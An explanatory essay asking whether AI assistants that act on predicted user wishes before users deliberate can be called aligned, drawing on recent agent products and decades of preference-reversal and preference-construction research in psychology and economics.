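# Whether AI that acts on predicted preferences undermines the preferences it predicts

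## Assistants that act before the user has decided

An anticipatory assistant is an AI system that, unlike a conventional chatbot, acts or prepares to act on a predicted wish before the user has asked or decided. It infers what the user probably wants next from stored data, such as past orders, messages and calendar entries, and from the current situation, such as the day of the week. Its actions can range from looking up a few facts to spending the user's money.

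Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all introduced assistants of this general kind in September and October 2026. The familiar worry in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, is that such products will predict wrongly. Another worry remains even when nobody can point to a mistake. Decades of psychological experiments suggest that people often work out what they prefer only while they are choosing. If an assistant acts before the user has done this, it is unclear what it was predicting and whether it can be called aligned with the user.

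### How much deliberation is left

Suppose an assistant has access to a user's food-delivery account. On most Fridays the user orders dinner, sometimes from restaurant A and sometimes from restaurant B. At five o'clock one Friday, before the user has thought about dinner, the assistant predicts A. The assistant's next action determines how much opportunity the user still has to deliberate, meaning to weigh the options, even briefly, before choosing.

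The mildest thing the assistant can do is prepare in the background. It checks that both restaurants are open and fetches their menus, but shows the user nothing. When the user thinks about dinner at six, the assistant can answer faster but doesn't otherwise affect the choice, unless it fetched only A's menu, which would slightly favor A.

A suggestion goes further, as when the user's phone shows a message proposing dinner from restaurant A. The user can still weigh A against restaurant B, but A is on the screen and the user has to remember B. With a draft, the assistant has also filled a basket with the usual dishes, and the user can place the order with one tap. The user now decides whether to approve this order, which is a narrower question than where to eat.

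At the next stage, the assistant acts but lets the user cancel. It orders from A and sends a notice that cancellation is free for ten minutes. A user who does nothing now gets dinner from A instead of no dinner, and one who misses the notice never deliberates. After ten minutes, nobody can undo the order. The user may still think that B would have been nicer, but can no longer change the meal.

A standing instruction does not belong on this scale, because the user has already decided. If the user has told the app to order from A every Friday at six, the software only carries out that decision. In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between their own system and always-on assistants such as OpenClaw and Hermes, which they say act largely on schedules and routines that users specify.

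### Systems in use and in research

The system that Hu and colleagues built, ProAct, is a clear case of preparation. It uses the idle time between a user's messages. After each exchange, a predictor reads the conversation so far together with a stored memory of the user, and produces a short list of needs that may come up next. Each entry carries a reason, a confidence level and a plan for finding the relevant information. ProAct drops entries with a confidence below 0.6 and scores the rest from 0 to 100 on four counts: relevance to the user (r), the size of the gap in what the system knows (g), value beyond what memory already holds (v) and timeliness (t). In the default setting the overall score is a plain average:

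S = 0.25r + 0.25g + 0.25v + 0.25t

ProAct runs a search for each candidate that scores at least 60. In the paper's example, a user asks for a project review meeting at ten the next morning. The predictor proposes preparing slides for it, which scores 95, 80, 90 and 95 on the four criteria, for an overall score of 90. ProAct then gathers progress notes and risks into a short document and, as a last step, either pushes it to the user at once, queues it for a later reply or stores it silently. Even if ProAct pushes the document at once, it only shows the user information and doesn't commit them to anything.

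Hu and colleagues tested ProAct on 200 invented scenarios in which a program played the user. Covering everything essential took 6.91 conversational turns with ProAct, compared with 8.11 with an assistant that only responds. Background searching without prediction barely helped (8.04), so prediction accounts for most of the gain. But the simulated user worked through a list of needs that existed before the conversation began, so every prediction was either right or wrong. In one scenario, a young analyst asks how much the employer adds to retirement savings, and the list already contains the follow-up question of how to enrol. The result is good evidence that anticipation saves effort when needs are settled in advance, but the test did not cover users who have yet to decide what they need.

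Commercial assistants do more than prepare, though they mostly check with the user before the last step. OpenAI launched its always-on agents, named dots, in September 2026 and extended them to its cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan on December 2. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that they "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Few people would need to deliberate about whether they want $300 back, so this is about as safe a prediction as an assistant can make.

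Other examples involve matters of taste. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a personal agent that suggests ideas without being asked. Muse can act on details that a person mentioned only once, and Meta's examples are turning a saved recipe video into a grocery list and suggesting a menu for a dinner party. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, so the Friday order would reach a Muse user as a draft.

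Claude Duet, which Anthropic opened as a research preview in October, also checks with users before it acts for them. It sends a brief each morning and otherwise writes only when something needs attention. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the system decides which matters need the user's attention, which can wait and when to ask before going ahead. This kind of anticipation is easy to overlook, because an assistant that never buys anything unasked can still determine which questions its user gets to consider.

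An assistant that buys dinner before its user has thought about dinner is an extreme case for now. Hardly anyone uses outside agents for such errands. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Uber had counted four rides booked by outside agents in one week, and that DoorDash and Airbnb also saw negligible activity. The point at which an assistant must ask the user can be adjusted, however. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users of dots partly set this point themselves by defining what a dot may do on its own.

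Companies also have a commercial reason to make assistants anticipate more. In *The AI Assistant Wars*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) looks back on nearly forty years of attempts and argues that earlier assistants suffered from a blank-page problem, which proactive ones help to overcome. If Siegler is right, anticipation is most useful to people who do not know what to ask for. Those people are also the least likely to have already ranked their options.

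### Preference, acceptance and endorsement

In the dinner case, the user prefers A to B on a given evening if they rank A above B for that evening. A user can have a vaguer wish without ranking the two. They may want hot food soon, for example, but if both restaurants can provide it, that wish is not a preference for either one.

People also have preferences about how an assistant should help them, which are easy to confuse with their preferences about the thing it is helping with. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, sort preferences about help into five kinds, including when the assistant should interrupt and how much autonomy it should have (for example, "Always ask before purchases over $50"). They trained an assistant on simulated users and then let it adapt to individuals. In a study with 34 participants, people reported more satisfaction, trust and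 comfort as the assistant adapted. This is encouraging if the goal is an assistant that interrupts at better moments. But a user can feel strongly about the $50 rule and have no preference between two restaurants, and an assistant can follow the rule perfectly without learning anything about the user's view of the restaurants.

Acceptance means that the user leaves the assistant's action uncorrected. A user who eats the meal from A has accepted the order, but may have done so out of hunger or because the cancellation window had closed. Endorsement means that the user approves of the action after considering it and its alternatives, so a user who endorses the order from A must have thought about B at some point.

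Acceptance is much the easier of the two to record, and developers use it. Xuan and colleagues report that the developers of an earlier system, Proactive Agent, used people's accept-or-reject judgements to train a reward model, which scores how good an AI system's output is. The developers then used this model to tune whether the agent should offer help. An acceptance gets the same label whether the person compared the offer with its alternatives or accepted it without much thought.

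### The argument

With these terms in place, the case against calling an anticipatory assistant aligned has three premises.

1. An assistant is aligned with a user's preferences on a decision only if it does what the user prefers there.
2. On many decisions, the user has no ranking of the options until deliberation constructs one.
3. An anticipatory assistant acts before deliberation, and so prevents or alters it.

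Therefore, on those decisions, the assistant's action matches no preference that the user already has.

In the dinner example, the user ranks neither restaurant above the other at five o'clock. Left alone, the user would have thought about it at six, remembered having noodles for lunch and chosen B, or perhaps A. The assistant orders from A at five past five, before the user has a ranking for the order to match. If premise 1 requires a ranking that exists when the assistant acts, the assistant is not aligned with the user's preferences on this decision, however well it has studied the user's last fifty Fridays.

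Premise 1 is a proposal about what "aligned" should mean, so no experiment could refute it. Premise 2 is an empirical claim, supported mainly by experiments in which people's rankings changed with the way the experimenter asked for them. Its scope depends on how broadly "many" is read, but it does not cover every case. A user who is allergic to half of B's menu has a ranking before deliberating, and so perhaps does one who has eaten at A every Friday for a year and remembers liking it.

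Whether premise 3 is true depends on the assistant's design. It is nearly false for ProAct, which prepares silently and leaves the user to think as before. It is fully true when a dinner order arrives before the user has considered dinner and nobody can cancel it. Suggestions and drafts fall in between, because the user still deliberates, but with one option already presented.

The conclusion as stated needs only the timing part of premise 3. If no ranking exists before deliberation and the assistant acts before deliberation, its action matches no existing ranking. The part about preventing or altering deliberation answers the objection that the order might match the ranking the user forms later. If the assistant has prevented deliberation, the user may never rank A and B. If it has altered deliberation, the user forms the ranking with A's food already on the way, so a match between the ranking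 and the order is weaker evidence that the assistant got anything right.

A defender of the assistant can appeal to the ranking the user would have formed if left alone. An assistant might forecast that ranking quite accurately, which is compatible with the argument, but the forecast would match a choice the user never made. Whether matching such a choice is enough for alignment is a substantive dispute about premise 1.

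The conclusion also does not show that the assistant has defied the user, because an order from A that matches no preference does not go against one either. The argument applies to people too. Someone who brings home dinner for a partner who has not thought about food yet is in the same position, and most people would call that considerate. Anyone who finds it absurd to fault that person for it has a reason to think premise 1 is too strict. A user who has said "just get me something" has expressed a preference for not deliberating. Ordering from either restaurant satisfies that preference, though the order still matches no ranking of the two.

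### Claims about later preferences

Everything so far concerns a single evening. Critics of anticipatory systems often have a stronger claim in mind, that such systems change what people want, and this claim needs separate evidence.

Suppose the assistant orders from A on ten Fridays in a row. Any of four things could then be true. The user may have had no ranking at five o'clock on any of the Fridays, so there was no preference to predict. The user may have been about to form a ranking each time but never did because the food was already coming, so the action replaced the forming of a preference. The user may have come to like A more, either from eating its food or from mistakenly believing they had chosen the orders themselves, so the prediction changed a preference. Or the orders may have changed only the record and not the user's tastes, and a system that learns from the record infers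 a strong liking for A.

Switching the assistant off for a few weeks would help distinguish between the last two. If the user now picks A more often than before the ten Fridays, and more often than similar users who never had the assistant, the user's preference has probably changed. If the user goes back to alternating between A and B while the learned model keeps predicting A, the change was in the record. Neither result would show whether a ranking existed at five o'clock on the original Fridays. Even a user who firmly preferred B from the start, and to whom premise 2 therefore does not apply, could end up preferring A after ten weeks of A's cooking.

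## Preference reversals and the construction of preferences

Premise 2 of the argument is that on many decisions people have no ranking of the options until they deliberate. The oldest experimental support for it comes from simple gambles. If a person already ranks one bet above another, their answers should reflect that ranking whether a researcher asks which bet they would rather play or how much money each bet is worth to them. Psychologists and economists use the term procedure invariance for the principle that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same ranking.

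In the 1960s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people rely mainly on the probabilities when they choose between bets, but mainly on the amounts of money when they price them. If so, researchers should be able to design two bets so that a person chooses one but sets a higher price on the other, a pattern called a preference reversal.

### The original experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested the idea on pairs that each combined a safer bet with a long shot. In one pair, the safer bet offered a .99 chance to win $4 and a .01 chance to lose $1. The long shot offered a .33 chance to win $16 and a .67 chance to lose $2. Their expected values, meaning the average result over many plays, are almost equal:

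Safer bet: .99 × $4 − .01 × $1 = $3.95

Long shot: .33 × $16 − .67 × $2 = $3.94

In Experiment I, 173 male students imagined playing such bets. Each student picked the bet he would rather play from every pair and rated how strongly he preferred it, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). After about an hour of other work, he saw the bets again one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which he would sell the ticket.

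The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but they strongly tended to price the long shot higher. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students were not indifferent when they chose. The strength of their preference for the safer bet averaged 3.10 when their later prices were inconsistent with the choice and 3.06 when they were consistent with it.

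Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether simple slips could explain the result. The responses in Experiment I divide as follows.

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | a = 8.5% | b = 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | c = 3.1% | d = 45.9% |

Suppose that one true ranking lies behind both answers, that the true ranking favors the safer bet with probability p, and that people sometimes report the opposite of what they prefer, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. Both error rates then cancel out, which leaves

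p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side reaches its maximum of .25 when p is one half. In the data, it was about .295 in Experiment I and above .25 in the other two experiments, so no value of p fits. But the calculation assumes that everybody errs at the same rates, an assumption economists have recently revisited.

In Experiment II, students gave buying prices, the most they would pay to play each bet. They reversed about half of their choices of the safer bet, compared with 83% in Experiment I. People usually demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it, so selling leaves more room to overprice a long shot. Selling prices for the long shots in Experiment I averaged $3.56 above expected value, while buying prices in Experiment II averaged four cents below it. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the prizes were smaller in Experiment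 II. Standard utility theory does not explain the drop in reversals, because it allows none with selling prices but some with buying prices. Paying to play changes what the player ends up with.

Across the 49 pairs in Experiment II, students' prices and choices depended on different features of the bets. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safer bet's prize, the more students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of .55), but the size of the prizes had almost no relation to which bet they chose (−.03). Their choices depended instead on the possible losses, which had no such effect on their prices.

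In Experiment III, fourteen students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money and could win up to $8. Each student answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers before the final, binding one. After a student priced a bet, the wheel produced a random offer, and the experimenter bought the bet for that amount if it was at least as high as the student's price. Otherwise the student played the bet. His price determined only whether he sold the bet, not how much he received, so he had no reason to bargain and did best by stating what the bet was worth to him. Even so, six students reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five more did so some of the time. The sample was small, but carelessness is a poor explanation for the reversals because the students had reconsidered their answers twice.

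### A student who could not settle on a correction

An experimenter then interviewed the 11 students who had reversed their preferences and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after seeing how their answers could cost them money, and two refused to change anything.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also released a transcript of an interview with one student, who had chosen a 35/36 chance to win 400 points over an 11/36 chance to win 1,600 all three times. His final prices were 400 points for the safer bet and 550 for the riskier one. He explained the 550 as roughly a third of the prize, because his chance of winning was about one in three, and left out the 150 points he could lose. He had priced the safer bet at 400 because it could not pay more. But when he compared the bets directly, he talked about how likely he was to lose.

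Lichtenstein took him through a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to a person but together leave them poorer. He would buy the long shot for 550 points, since he had said it was worth that much. He would swap it for the safer bet, which he preferred. Then he would sell the safer bet for 401 points, one more than his price. He would then own no bet and be 149 points poorer, and the trades could start again.

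The student saw the problem at once but was unwilling to give up either answer. He could lower his price for the long shot to 399, but only "to make myself look rational", because he would not really sell it for so little. He could switch his choice to the long shot, but he would not be happier playing it. He had not decided by the end of the interview. He had two ways of judging the bets and apparently no underlying ranking to settle which was right. A person who worked out a separate answer to each question would behave this way, although one student under pressure from an experimenter is weak evidence on its own.

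### Gamblers and skeptical economists

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, took the experiment to the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas because students with small stakes might simply be bad at gambling. A professional dealer ran it. The 44 players who finished at least one game used their own money, and seven of them worked as dealers in the city. On the favorable bets, players chose the safer bet 229 times and later set a higher price on the long shot in 185 of those cases (81%).

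The figure was higher for one pair of bets. The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24, and the long shot gave a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. Slovic reports in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that 87% of those who chose the safer bet from this pair set a higher price on the long shot. The stakes were real but small, since a chip was worth five cents in most games.

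The casino study also included bad bets, which players could pay the dealer to take. Of two bad bets, players sometimes chose the one with the large possible loss, and in 85 of 112 such cases (76%) they then offered more to get rid of that bet than the other. This helps to rule out the idea that people just inflate their selling prices, because a habit of asking for too much would have worked against this pattern. The 76% is less reliable than the 81% because Lichtenstein and Slovic excluded about a third of the responses to bad bets, mostly cases where a player had priced one bet in a pair as good and the other as bad.

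Economists had reason to hope that preference reversals would go away. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott ran a series of experiments that they described as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Slovic recounts that they listed thirteen possible explanations that would make reversals irrelevant to economics, including that psychologists had run the earlier studies. They strengthened the financial incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, tested for bargaining habits and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. Another economist, Robert Reilly, later placed the money on a desk in front of each participant and found somewhat fewer reversals, but still a substantial number.

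### What a reversal implies

Slovic sets out the logical problem that a reversal creates. Let H stand for the safer bet, with its high chance of winning, and L for the long shot. C_H and C_L are the prices the person sets on them. The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", and ~ means that the person is indifferent between two things. A reversal is then this pair of answers:

H ≻ L and C_L > C_H

Under procedure invariance, the price of a bet is the sum of money that the person would find exactly as good as the bet if they had to choose between them. That gives C_H ~ H and C_L ~ L, and therefore

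C_H ~ H ≻ L ~ C_L

Suppose someone chooses bet H over bet L but sets a higher price on L (C_L) than on H (C_H). If each price is the sum they would treat as equal to the bet in a choice, they are indifferent between C_H and H, prefer H to L, and are indifferent between L and C_L. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z, even if they are indifferent at one of the two steps. Transitivity would therefore mean that this person prefers C_H to C_L, but C_L is more money, and they prefer more money to less. So a reversal implies that their preferences are intransitive, that at least one price differs from the sum they would treat as equal to the bet in a choice (a failure of procedure invariance), or both.

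The distinction matters for premise 2. Someone whose preferences run in a circle has no ranking, even if we look only at their choices. But when someone's prices disagree with their choices, the choices may still be consistent with each other, and an assistant could then learn a ranking from them.

One more question can separate the two explanations. Suppose Lichtenstein had offered the student in the interview a sure 475 points as an alternative to either bet. He would surely have taken the points over the safer bet, which could win him at most 400. If he had preferred the long shot to the points, his choices would have formed a circle: the safer bet over the long shot, the long shot over 475 points, and 475 points over the safer bet. If he had taken the points over the long shot, his choices would have been consistent, and his price of 550 would have been too high judged by those choices.

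In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman applied a diagnostic procedure to a new set of reversals. Participants reversed their preferences at the usual rate of 40 to 50%. Only about 10% of the reversals involved intransitive preferences, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. In nearly two-thirds of all cases, the cause was an excessive price on the long shot. The price was excessive only in the sense that the person preferred that amount of money to the bet when offered a choice between them. As Slovic points out, this does not show that choices express people's true preferences and that the prices are wrong.

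### Why prices favor long shots

The leading explanation is scale compatibility, the idea that people give more weight to a feature of an option when it is in the same units as the answer they have to give. Prices and prizes are both amounts of money, while a probability is harder to convert into dollars. Someone pricing a long shot can start from the $16 prize and adjust downward for the risk, and people typically adjust too little. Choosing between bets doesn't require naming an amount, so the prize doesn't get this extra weight.

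If compatibility causes reversals, they should be less common when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky tested this in 1990 with prizes such as a week's pass to all the movie theaters in town or a dinner for two. The rate of reversals fell from 41% with monetary prizes to 24%. Compatibility therefore seems to account for a good part of the effect, but it leaves many reversals unexplained.

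Preference reversals also occur without risk. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Across choices of this kind, participants took the earlier payment 74% of the time. When they stated the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each payment, they named a higher sum for the later one 75% of the time.

Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, used cameras to record where 24 people looked as they made 100 choices between gambles and priced 100 single gambles. When choosing, participants looked at a gamble's probability slightly more often than at its prize (4.3 looks against 3.9). When pricing, they looked more at the prize (6.7 against 6.1). In 37% of the closely matched pairs, they chose the safer gamble both times they saw the pair but priced the riskier one higher. The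 opposite pattern occurred in less than 1% of pairs.

Choosing and pricing differ in many ways, however, so the shift in gaze might have nothing to do with money. In *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021) tested this by comparing two ways of evaluating the same gambles. One group of students in Cologne set a selling price on each gamble. Another group ranked the gambles in sets of six from most to least desirable, with no mention of prices. The ratio of looks at prizes to looks at probabilities averaged 1.42 in the pricing group and 0.73 in the ranking group. Afterward, both groups chose between the gambles in pairs. When people chose the safer gamble, they contradicted their earlier evaluation 46.8% of the time in the pricing group and 8.6% of the time in the ranking group.

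Asking students to rank the gambles instead of pricing them did not make their answers consistent with their choices, though. When students in the ranking group chose the long shot, they had ranked the safer gamble higher 46.4% of the time, compared with 5.0% in the pricing group. Ranking produced fewer reversals overall, but most of them went in the opposite direction. So even a method that leaves out prices does not simply reveal the ranking people later use to choose.

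The evidence that gaze causes the reversals is weaker. Screens with six gambles differ from screens with one, which may have affected the result, although it held in several checks for this. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found a modest link between looking at a long shot and overpricing it when they analyzed individual gambles.

### Two assistants that learn from the same person

Slovic concluded from this research that people often construct their preferences, meaning that they form a ranking while choosing or answering instead of revealing one they already had. He begins his article with a joke, borrowed from Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler, about three baseball umpires. One calls balls and strikes as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks preferences often resemble the last umpire's calls.

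This creates a difficulty for anyone building an assistant, and the results of Kim and colleagues make it possible to work through an example. They described how people value a gamble with the formula

U = p × a^α

where p is the probability of winning, a is the amount, and α sets how much weight the amount gets. When they fitted the formula to participants' choices, α averaged 0.77. When they fitted it to the same people's prices, it averaged 1.03.

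Suppose two assistants gamble on behalf of this average participant. One has learned α only from the participant's choices, and the other only from their prices. Both have to pick between an 84% chance of $20 and a 24% chance of $70, which each have an expected value of $16.80.

| What the assistant learned from | Value of 84% chance of $20 | Value of 24% chance of $70 | Bet it picks |
|---|---|---|---|
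| Choices (α = 0.77) | 8.4 | 6.3 | 84% chance of $20 |
| Prices (α = 1.03) | 18.4 | 19.1 | 24% chance of $70 |

The assistants pick opposite bets, and neither has made a statistical mistake. Collecting more choices for one and more prices for the other would only make each more confident. Each would also do well when tested on the kind of answer it learned from. Under Premise 1, an aligned assistant does what the user prefers, but we can't tell which of these two is aligned until we decide whether the choices or the prices count as the preference.

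Real assistants could easily encounter both kinds of evidence. A spending limit that a user sets for an item is a kind of price, and a past order is a choice. A developer who feeds both into one model has to decide how much weight to give each, and cannot tell from the data alone which weighting matches what the user wants.

Constructed preferences can be predictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the reversals before they ran their experiments, and Kim and colleagues' participants made the same choice about 79% of the time when they saw a pair again. An assistant could forecast a person's choice quite accurately even if the person has not yet formed a ranking and would give a different one if asked a different question.

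### How far the evidence reaches

People in these experiments judged unfamiliar bets, such as an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points. Someone choosing between two restaurants they know well, by contrast, may already have a lasting preference. Experience seems to matter even for gambles, since economists eventually eliminated reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

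The researchers also deliberately matched the bets closely. In the example of the two assistants, raising the safer prize from $20 to $22 would make both pick the safer bet. People's reversals are more persistent than this example suggests. In 1982 Werner Pommerehne, Friedrich Schneider and Peter Zweifel gave one bet in each pair a higher expected value and still found a substantial share of reversals. But no reversal experiment suggests that people lack a ranking when one option is plainly better, as $20 is than $10. The experiments support premise 2 best where the options are new to the user and about equally good.

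Even there, contradictory answers do not prove that people had no ranking beforehand. They might have had one and expressed it badly when asked for a price. Shubatt and Yang (2024) defend a theory of this kind in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*. A long shot is hard to compare with a sure sum because it offers a bigger prize but a smaller chance of getting it. On their account, people who are unsure about the comparison name a price nearer the middle of the possible range, which raises their price for a long shot. An almost certain bet is easy to compare with cash, so they price it close to what they think it is worth.

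The theory implies that reversals should disappear if people value the bets in a different unit. Shubatt and Yang first reproduced the usual reversals, then had participants value bets in probabilities instead of money. The reversals disappeared for the group as a whole. This fits the view that people have a single set of preferences and report them with varying accuracy. Slovic could reply that the result again shows people's answers depending on the question. The experiment fits both views because it measured only people's answers, not any preferences they had beforehand.

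Random error is also harder to rule out than Lichtenstein and Slovic's calculation suggested. Suppose someone mildly prefers a riskier option but chooses carelessly, and picks the safer one 40% of the time. They take more care when setting prices, and their prices favor the safer option only 10% of the time. The two methods disagree by 30 percentage points even though the person has one stable preference. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) calculated how large such gaps can become when people differ in their tastes and make more random errors in one task than in the other. They reexamined 323 earlier experiments and found that about 80% were statistically compatible with stable preferences.

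Those experiments gave O'Donoghue and colleagues only group totals, but they also had newer data that linked each person's choices to the same person's prices, which allows a much more sensitive test. Assuming that tastes and errors both follow a bell curve, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 sets of responses. The deviations had no consistent direction. When people compared a sure sum with a gamble, they tended to be more cautious in their choices than in their prices if the gamble had two possible outcomes, and more cautious in their prices if it had three. A developer who tried to correct for reversals by lowering every price on a long shot would therefore make some estimates worse.

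## What a predicted preference could be right about

Slovic uses a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of what a preference is. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, preferences exist as body temperature does, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second calls pitches as they are, which corresponds to the view that people know their preferences directly, the way they know the multiplication table. The third says a pitch is nothing until he calls it. He represents the view that people commonly form a preference when somebody asks for it.

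Each umpire would explain preference reversals differently. If people knew their preferences as they know the multiplication table, hardly anyone would choose the safer bet and then set a higher price on the long shot. If preferences are like body temperature, at least one of those two answers is a misreading. In the last umpire's view, both answers are genuine because there was no earlier preference to misreport. Premise 2 of the argument against anticipatory assistants holds only if the last umpire is right about many decisions. Even then, an assistant that predicts restaurant A may be predicting something real.

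### Four possible targets

Suppose the user in the dinner example has ordered from A on 35 of the last 50 Fridays, and at five o'clock the assistant predicts A. That prediction could be about any of four things.

A predicted preference could be right about a stored ranking, which the user already has in memory and would retrieve if asked. A prediction that the user prefers A to B is right in this sense if the user's stored ranking puts A above B at the time the prediction is about. If the user has no stored ranking of A and B at that time, the prediction cannot be right about it, however good the assistant's data.

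The assistant could instead be predicting what the user would choose under a stated procedure, for example if the app showed both menus at six with A's at the top. Such a prediction can be true of a user who hasn't ranked the restaurants yet, just as a glass can be fragile before anyone drops it. But the prediction has to include the procedure, because the same user might pick whichever restaurant is at the top.

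The prediction could also be a probability, such as a 70% chance that the user picks A on a Friday like this one. No single dinner can show whether this is right. Testing it requires collecting many predictions of 70% and checking whether about 70% of them come true. The probability also depends on the assistant's information. If the user never orders from A after having noodles for lunch, an assistant that sees a lunch receipt for noodles should predict B, while 70% may be the best estimate for an assistant without the receipt.

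Finally, the assistant could be predicting endorsement, meaning that the user will approve of dinner from A after eating it and thinking about B. Acting on the prediction can help make it true. A hungry user might endorse whichever restaurant's food arrives. Either prediction would then be correct, so the assistant's success is no evidence about which restaurant the user prefers.

The same prediction can be right about some of these targets and wrong about others. On a given Friday, a user might have no stored ranking, choose B if the app showed both menus, and still happily endorse A if A's food came. The prediction of A then matches no stored ranking and is wrong about the choice, but it is right about endorsement and may be reasonable as a 70% probability. Premise 2 rules out only a stored ranking, so a prediction could still be right about any of the other three targets.

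### The dispute over inherent preferences

In 2008 the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson, who had done well-known work on how people construct preferences, argued that the field had taken the idea of construction too far. He gave the example of a pillow he had liked at once, which he took as a sign of a dormant preference he'd had before he came across it. *The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008) reports that Simonson defined such inherent preferences as "stable preference components or dispositions" that a person has over a long period, even before any choice tests them.

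Simonson also argued that researchers choose methods that are likely to show construction. Kivetz and colleagues largely agree, and add that researchers in this field build their reputations on surprising effects and seldom check whether those effects last. The same criticism applies to the gambling experiments, because closely matched bets are useful for finding reversals but reveal little about how often people lack a ranking in daily life.

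Some demonstrations of construction even depend on people having stable preferences. Suppose the food app adds a restaurant C, which sells the same food as A at a higher price. Few people would order from C, but A now looks like a bargain, and some users who would have picked B switch to A. C can have this effect, known as a decoy effect, only on users who already prefer to pay less for the same food. Tversky and Simonson combined the stable and the constructed part in one formula in 1993:

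V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

Here v(x) is the value of option x to the user regardless of the alternatives, g(x, S) is the boost x gets from the set of options S, and θ is the weight of that boost. If A is worth 6.0 and B 6.4, the user picks B when those are the only options. If adding C gives A a boost of 1 and B none, and θ is 0.5, A rises to 6.5 and the user picks A. If B were worth 8, the user would pick B with or without C.

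If the formula is right, people have a ranking before they choose, and the context can overturn it only when the options are close. But people always choose from some set of options, so researchers have to infer v from choices that context has already influenced. A skeptic can therefore doubt that v describes anything in the person's head.

Kivetz and colleagues prefer to speak of dispositions toward broad qualities such as comfort or speed. A child who has never eaten chocolate may already have a disposition toward sweet food, and will prefer chocolate to broccoli after tasting both. This is plausible, but it is compatible with much of premise 2. The Friday user may have a lasting love of spicy food and dislike of waiting. If A's food is spicier and B delivers faster, these dispositions don't rank the restaurants until the user decides how much a quick dinner matters tonight. An assistant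 that knew both dispositions perfectly would still have to make that trade-off itself.

James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne replied to Simonson in *Preference construction and preference stability: Putting the pillow to rest*. They found the notion of an inherent preference unclear and argued that constructed preferences can be stable. A person can work out an answer afresh each time and still reach the same one, as when adding up the same column of figures twice. They also pointed out that context can influence how much people enjoy a thing, as well as what they expect to enjoy, so liking a pillow on first contact doesn't prove that the preference already existed. Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is hard to test whether an inherent preference or something about the store made Simonson like the pillow.

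If Bettman, Luce and Payne are right, a long run of identical orders is good evidence of what the user will choose next Friday under the same conditions, but much weaker evidence that the user has a ranking in memory at five o'clock.

### What experience changes

According to Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, most researchers take the middle position that people construct preferences when a type of product is new to them and develop stable ones as they gain experience. In one of their experiments, 39 students made 12 choices, each from three microwave ovens that differed in price, capacity and power. Afterward the students rated all six ovens in the study. In 60% of the choices in the first half of the experiment, they had passed over an oven that they later rated higher than the one they chose. In the second half this fell to 49%, and the students also chose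 faster.

The students improved, but only modestly. Someone picking at random from three ovens would go against their own ratings about two-thirds of the time, so the students began close to chance and were still far from consistent at the end. They also made their later choices closer in time to the ratings, which may explain part of the improvement.

The kind of experience matters too. In another experiment, Hoeffler and Ariely had 84 students choose between unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the points they earned toward the students' pay. Some students first practiced on hard choices, where a less unpleasant noise earned fewer points. Others practiced on easy ones, where two identical noises earned different points. In the next 45 choices, the students who had practiced on easy choices felt surer of their preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely nevertheless conclude that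 hard choices did more to stabilize preferences, though the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of inconsistent choices.

A long order history can therefore be misleading. A user who has tapped "reorder" on fifty Fridays may feel sure about A without ever weighing A's food against B's faster delivery.

Economists found a similar limit when they tried to remove preference reversals through market experience. Slovic describes a 1986 experiment in which Marc Knez and Vernon Smith let participants trade the bets with each other and still observed reversals. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien also observed reversals, even when they used a money pump to exploit inconsistent participants. Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) eventually eliminated reversals using markets with repetition, feedback and penalties.

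These markets may have helped participants discover what they wanted, but they may also have taught them to match their prices to their choices because inconsistent answers cost money. The student in Lichtenstein's interview who offered to lower a price just to look rational would have seemed consistent in such a market. People who order dinner also choose repeatedly, but they don't lose money for being inconsistent, and they never taste the meal they didn't order.

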